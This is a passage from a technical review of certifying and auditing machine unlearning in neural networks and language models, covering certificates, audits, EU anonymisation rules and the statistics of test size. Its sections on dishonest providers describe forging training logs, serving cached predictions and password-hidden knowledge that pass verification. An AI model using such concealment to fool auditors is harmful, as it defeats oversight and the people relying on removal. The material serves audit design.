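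Certified unlearning allows a stated difference from retraining. Let *U*(θ) be the unlearned model and *R* a retrained one, both partly random. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set *S* of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(\theta)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in S]+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[R\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U(\theta)\in S]+\delta$$

Setting ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning, and a small δ allows for rare outcomes that break the rule. Suppose δ = 0 and someone receives one of the two models with equal probability. They can identify it with probability at most *e*^ε/(1 + *e*^ε), which is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.3% for ε = 5.

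A certificate can also limit how well anyone can recover a fact. Suppose the World Health Organization's founding year appears only in the forget set. The retained data are then the same whether the year is 1948 or 1949, and so is the retrained model. The unlearned model in each case is within ε of that retrained model, so the two unlearned models are within 2ε of each other. At ε = 0.1, nobody could tell from the weights which year was used more than 55% of the time. If the retained data contain clues to the year, the certificate does not limit what those clues reveal.

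*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) reports that most certificates require a convex loss. A strictly convex loss has at most one lowest point, so a developer can calculate how far the edited weights could be from the retrained ones and add enough random noise to hide the gap. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) describes an early version of this method, which adds noise to the training loss, with the amount based on how large a gradient the edit could leave on the retained data.

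A neural network's loss has many low points, and retraining may reach a different one. Only a few methods have certificates for such losses. They include a form of noisy fine-tuning called model clipping, and rewind-to-delete, whose analysis covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step. NPO, RMU and JensUn have no such certificate.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also built an audit that can refute a claimed ε. In each run, the auditor randomly picks half of a set of data batches. The developer's algorithm trains on that half and then unlearns it, without ever seeing the other half. The auditor then examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches were used. Guessing better than chance gives a lower bound on ε. In tests on small images and Shakespeare's text, the lower bounds were very small for model clipping and rewind-to-delete. They often exceeded 50 to 60 for uncertified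 methods, such as gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set.

Those large figures measure the combined leak about many batches, so they overstate the leak about any one batch. The highest bound the audit can reach also grows with the number of batches. Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that auditing works best with many small batches for uncertified methods and a few large batches for certified ones, so the bounds for the two kinds of method are not directly comparable. The auditor must also repeat training and unlearning many times, which is impractical for a large language model.

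### Knowledge near the forgotten examples

A certificate for the weights also covers anything a reader computes from them, because processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, nevertheless argue that traces can remain near forgotten examples. They made imperceptible changes to forgotten pictures and compared how often an unlearned network *m* and a retrained one *a* still gave the correct label *y*:

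$$r = \frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]}$$

Here *x′* is a randomly altered copy of the picture. Hsu and colleagues call an *r* above 1 residual knowledge. On CIFAR-10, they found it for more than 7% of the forgotten pictures.

They also offer a proof that such disagreement is inevitable when inputs have many dimensions. On a high-dimensional sphere, any region covering half the surface comes very close to almost every point. So if two networks disagree on half of all possible inputs, almost every input is close to one on which they disagree. But the proof assumes that the networks disagree this much, and the certificate doesn't establish that, because it only sets an upper limit on how much the two distributions may differ.

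Two networks retrained from different random seeds would also disagree near some pictures. If their recognition rates vary independently with the same distribution, the average of *r* is above 1 even though neither network has seen the forgotten data. The 7% should therefore be compared with the figure for two retrained networks.

Hsu and colleagues propose a remedy, RURK, which penalises a network for recognising altered copies of forgotten pictures. The resulting network misclassified more of the forgotten pictures than the retrained control did (14.6% against 9.5%) and took longer to relearn them (more than 30 epochs against about 17).

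### Why the weights cannot prove it

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can prove unlearning from the final weights. For example, a "model" that is just the average of its data is 4 when trained on 2, 4 and 6. It is still 4 when retrained without the 4, so nobody can tell from the model whether the 4 was in the data.

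Thudi and colleagues show that something similar can happen in neural networks. Each training step depends only on the average gradient of a small batch of examples. A dishonest developer can find every batch in the training log that contains the deleted example and search for a replacement that lacks the example but gives nearly the same gradient. The forged log leads to the same weights, apart from errors small enough to pass as numerical differences between computers. The developer can then claim to have unlearned the example without changing the model.

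They conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it ran a particular algorithm under outside scrutiny. They suggest using verifiable computation, a family of techniques that let an outsider check that a program ran as claimed.

This argument is about whether a developer used certain data. If an attacker can extract someone's phone number from the weights, the model contains it regardless of what the log records. Tests on the weights can therefore show that a claim of removal is false, but not that it is true. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal has the same limit because it compares what the procedure would produce given different answers.

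Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, propose a criterion that an auditor can check without a retrained model. The auditor compares the model's outputs on the retained data with its outputs on a mixture of retained and forgotten data. Unlearning passes if the outputs barely reveal which of the two the model received.

The size of the forget set matters here. If a share *p* of the mixture is forgotten data, the total variation distance between the two output distributions is

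$$p \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{forget}}, P_{\text{retain}}) \le p$$

With a forget set of 1%, this distance is at most 0.01 even if the model has forgotten nothing, so an auditor would have to judge the result relative to *p*.

### A provider who wants to pass

A company that serves a model over the internet also controls what an auditor sees. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes two ways a provider can fake unlearning in an image classifier without changing its internal representations. If asked to forget a whole class, the provider retrains only the final layer, so that the network gives nearly uniform probabilities on that class. If asked to forget particular pictures, the provider keeps a list of them. When someone submits a listed picture, the system returns the prediction it had made for another picture of the same class that was not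 in the training data.

These deceptions passed three tests of the outputs 97.0% of the time for classes and 97.7% for individual pictures. One test measured accuracy, one predicted whether a picture had been in the training data, and one compared predictions before and after unlearning. The list works only on exact matches, so an auditor could get past it by altering the pictures slightly, unless the provider also matched near-copies.

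Zhou and colleagues propose a verifier, RUV, that compares the activations of the original and submitted networks. It checks four things: whether the most active units have changed, how far each picture's activations have moved, whether its nearest neighbours are the same, and how closely it still resembles similar pictures. For each measure, RUV calculates how much more the forgotten pictures have changed than matched retained ones. It then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times to see what differences arise by chance, and accepts the submitted network only if at least two of the four differences are larger than chance would explain. It rejected 99.5% of the deceptions for classes and 99.8% of those for pictures.

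RUV tests whether unlearning changed the activations, which is a weaker requirement than removing the knowledge. For requests to unlearn individual pictures, it accepted networks unlearned with SCRUB about 95% of the time, and Zhou and colleagues count every acceptance as correct. Yet Siddiqui and colleagues used fine-tuning on other pictures to restore knowledge of pictures that SCRUB had supposedly removed. RUV also accepted 84% of networks that had unlearned only three-quarters of a requested class. It requires the original network and a trustworthy way to record activations, and Zhou and colleagues have tested it only on image classifiers.

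### What each test can miss

| Test | What it can miss | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and other output tests | Knowledge that the outputs hide, or that the provider conceals | Anyone who can query the model |
| Probes | Knowledge in the weights that the recorded activations lack, or in a form the probe cannot read | Anyone who can record activations |
| Held-out facts | Facts hidden separately from one another, and skills that do not split into independent parts | Anyone who can fine-tune the model and knows some of the forgotten facts |
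| Tampering up to a stated budget | Knowledge that needs a larger budget or a different attack | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power |
| Comparison with a retrained control | Knowledge that the control also works out from retained data | Usually only the developer, except for small models |

Deeb and Roger match tests to threats in a similar way. Direct questions measure how often a model reveals something by accident. Fine-tuning on a few examples measures whether an attacker can make the model useful again with little effort. Testing on held-out facts checks for information that a larger attack could recover. They think tests of whether a document was in the training data are unsuitable for preventing misuse, because such tests do not measure whether the model knows a particular fact.

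Output tests with a fixed pass mark can also mislead. Cosma and Finke passed a network if a test to identify training records was right between 45% and 55% of the time. On German Credit, one of their datasets, the test was right 70% of the time even for the control, which was retrained without the forgotten records.

### What European regulators ask for

EU data protection law uses a standard that depends on the attacker. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. The assessment covers all "means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, taking into account cost, time, available technology and who can access the model.

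The opinion also says that the assessment should consider direct access to the model, so filtering the outputs is not enough. Authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The developer has to document the claim, and an authority that cannot confirm it may find that the developer has not met its legal duty of accountability.

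The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) develop the standard for data in general. The public consultation ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the guidelines, the likelihood of identifying someone need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. An organisation's means of identifying someone include hiring a specialist and using foreseeable advances in technology. The EDPB warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, and recommends periodic reassessment because identification tends to become easier over time.

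Under the guidelines, data can also be anonymous for one party and personal for another. If someone else controls the key to encrypted data, its status for the party holding it depends on whether that party is reasonably likely to get it decrypted. By the same reasoning, a model with a password could be anonymous for most people who download it but not for whoever has the password.

These documents address whether data are anonymous. The guidelines expressly exclude the interpretation of legal duties to erase data, and neither document sets a threshold for hazardous knowledge. Their approach still applies to unlearning, because it requires a developer to specify who might try to recover the knowledge and with what resources.

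### A graded standard

The tests and legal criteria above can be combined into a standard with five grades, each with its own burden of evidence.

| Grade | Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model does not give the answers in ordinary use | Questions in many wordings, formats and languages |
| 2 | Users cannot extract the answers through the interface | Attacks by people who know the unlearning method, including fine-tuning if the provider offers it |
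| 3 | Someone with the weights cannot recover the answers within a stated budget | Held-out facts, probes, edits to activations, rounding of weights, and fine-tuning on related and unrelated text |
| 4 | The answers are no easier to recover than from a model that never learned them | The same attacks on a control, with an upper limit on the difference |
| 5 | The model does not contain the answers | A proof about the procedure, or an audited record of training without the material, and the tests for grade 4 to catch mistakes |

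One example of a grade 3 claim that anyone can try to refute would be that an attacker with the weights, half of the forgotten facts and 300 million tokens of related text can recover at most 5% of the remaining forgotten facts.

The facts used in the attack must be independent of those used in the test, or the attack may teach the model the answers. For grade 4, the best baseline is a retrained control. A developer who cannot afford one can plan ahead by writing several thousand invented facts and mixing a random half of them into the pretraining data. After training, the developer unlearns these planted facts along with the real ones. An auditor then attacks the model with some of the invented facts and tests it on the rest. The half that the model never saw provides the baseline, so the developer doesn't need a second model. Adding the facts during pretraining is important because facts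 added by fine-tuning seem easier to unlearn. Even so, a planted fact may be stored differently from one that appears in thousands of ordinary documents.

Researchers should report recovery at every attack budget rather than at one. Let *A*_u(*b*) and *A*_c(*b*) be the accuracy of the unlearned model and the control after an attack with budget *b*. If both rise together, the attack is probably teaching both models the knowledge. If *A*_u rises first, the unlearned model had a head start over the control. A curve that is flat up to 600 steps does not show what would happen at 10,000, the length of O'Brien and colleagues' attack.

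An attack that recovers nothing may be weak, so the auditor should also run it on a model with deliberately hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger did this with the birth years held in frozen layers. After correcting for guessing, their attack recovered about 80% of the facts the model had learned. If an attack recovers a share *s* of the hidden facts and a share *f* of the facts in the model under test, the best estimate of the share still in that model is *f*/*s*. The auditor should hide facts in several ways, such as using a separate trigger for each topic or scaling down weights by a constant, because *s* may differ greatly between methods.

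A check for general damage should confirm that the model keeps its scores on ordinary tasks and neighbouring subjects, since a broken model can fail every question. It should also confirm that the model learns invented facts as fast as the control does. If the model learns them more slowly, low recovery may reflect slow learning rather than missing knowledge.

### What 157 questions can show

Deeb and Roger tested each held-out set with 157 four-option questions. A model that guesses scores 25% on average, with a standard error of

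$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{157}} \approx 3.5\%$$

In a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, scores up to about 30.7% (48 correct answers) can't be distinguished from chance.

Suppose a model still knows a share *f* of the facts and guesses the rest. Its expected score is 0.25 + 0.75*f*, which reaches 30.7% at *f* ≈ 7.6%. A model that knows 12 of the 157 facts would therefore pass as ignorant about half the time. A model would have to know about 24 facts, or 15%, for the test to catch it at least 95% of the time.

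A pass also leaves wide uncertainty about how many facts the model still knows. At the 95% level, a score of 48 is compatible with up to 23 known facts, and a score of 39, almost exactly chance, with up to 11. Reports should give this upper limit, because "no significant difference from chance" can simply mean that the test was small.

If a model still knows about 0.95/√*N* of the facts, a test with *N* four-option questions will fail to detect this half the time. Using each of Deeb and Roger's five splits as the test set in turn would give 785 questions and lower this share from 7.6% to 3.4%. Reaching 1% would take about 9,000 independent facts. Fewer questions are needed if the model cannot answer them by guessing. If it answered none of 157 such questions correctly, the upper limit on the share of facts it still knows would be 1.9%, although a model may recognise an answer that it cannot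 produce unaided.

Several things weaken the test further:

- Comparing the model with a single control that answers another 157 questions adds the control's sampling error, which raises the 7.6% to about 11%. Giving both models the same questions, or using several controls, reduces this error.
- An attack that finds only 80% of hidden knowledge raises the 7.6% to 9.5%.
- Choosing the best of 36 combinations of learning rate and training length favours lucky scores. If the 36 scores were independent, the best score of a guessing model would average about 32%. The auditor should choose the settings on one set of facts and report the score on another, or give the control the same search.
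- Facts on one topic may return together. If 60 questions cover three topics and results within a topic have a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much information as 12 or 13 independent questions.

Image generators need a further correction, because another program usually judges whether a forgotten concept has reappeared. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) adds the error rates of these programs to the sampling error to get an upper limit on the total rate of leakage. For the sampling error, it uses Hoeffding's inequality:

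$$\Pr(\mu-\hat\mu\ge t)\le e^{-2nt^2}$$

Here μ is the true rate, μ̂ the measured rate and *n* the number of samples. Measuring a rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 samples. If the judging program is wrong 2% of the time, the limit cannot fall below 2%, no matter how many images the auditor generates. The inequality also assumes random samples, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for prompts unlike those in the test.

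### Can tests like these ever be enough?

No finite set of attacks can prove that knowledge is absent. Asking more questions does not help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise measure of how well the chosen attacks work. For a model with a password, *s* is zero for every attack that lacks the password. Grades 1 to 4 therefore apply only to named attacks and budgets, and they need new tests when better attacks appear. Only grade 5 is a claim of absence, and the evidence for it comes from the procedure.

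Repeated failure by capable attackers is still some evidence that the knowledge is gone. If the developer used an ordinary unlearning method, and attacks that reliably recover knowledge hidden in several different ways recover none from this model, it is more plausible that the knowledge was removed than that it was hidden. This inference is much weaker if the developer trained the model specifically to pass the tests.

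The opposite objection is that full removal may be more than the risk requires. A company that keeps its weights private and monitors its users may need only grade 2, and a publisher worried about word-for-word copying may be satisfied with grade 1. Stronger unlearning can also damage the model's knowledge of related subjects. But grade 2 would no longer be enough if the weights were stolen or the company later published them. A model with public weights needs at least grade 3 from the start.

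How much recovery is acceptable also depends on what the facts are. An average weights all facts equally, but a dangerous procedure may depend on a few steps that are hard to find elsewhere. A model that has lost 95% of the facts may still retain all of those steps. For hazardous knowledge, an auditor should list the critical items, report on each one, and test whether the model can help someone carry out the whole task.
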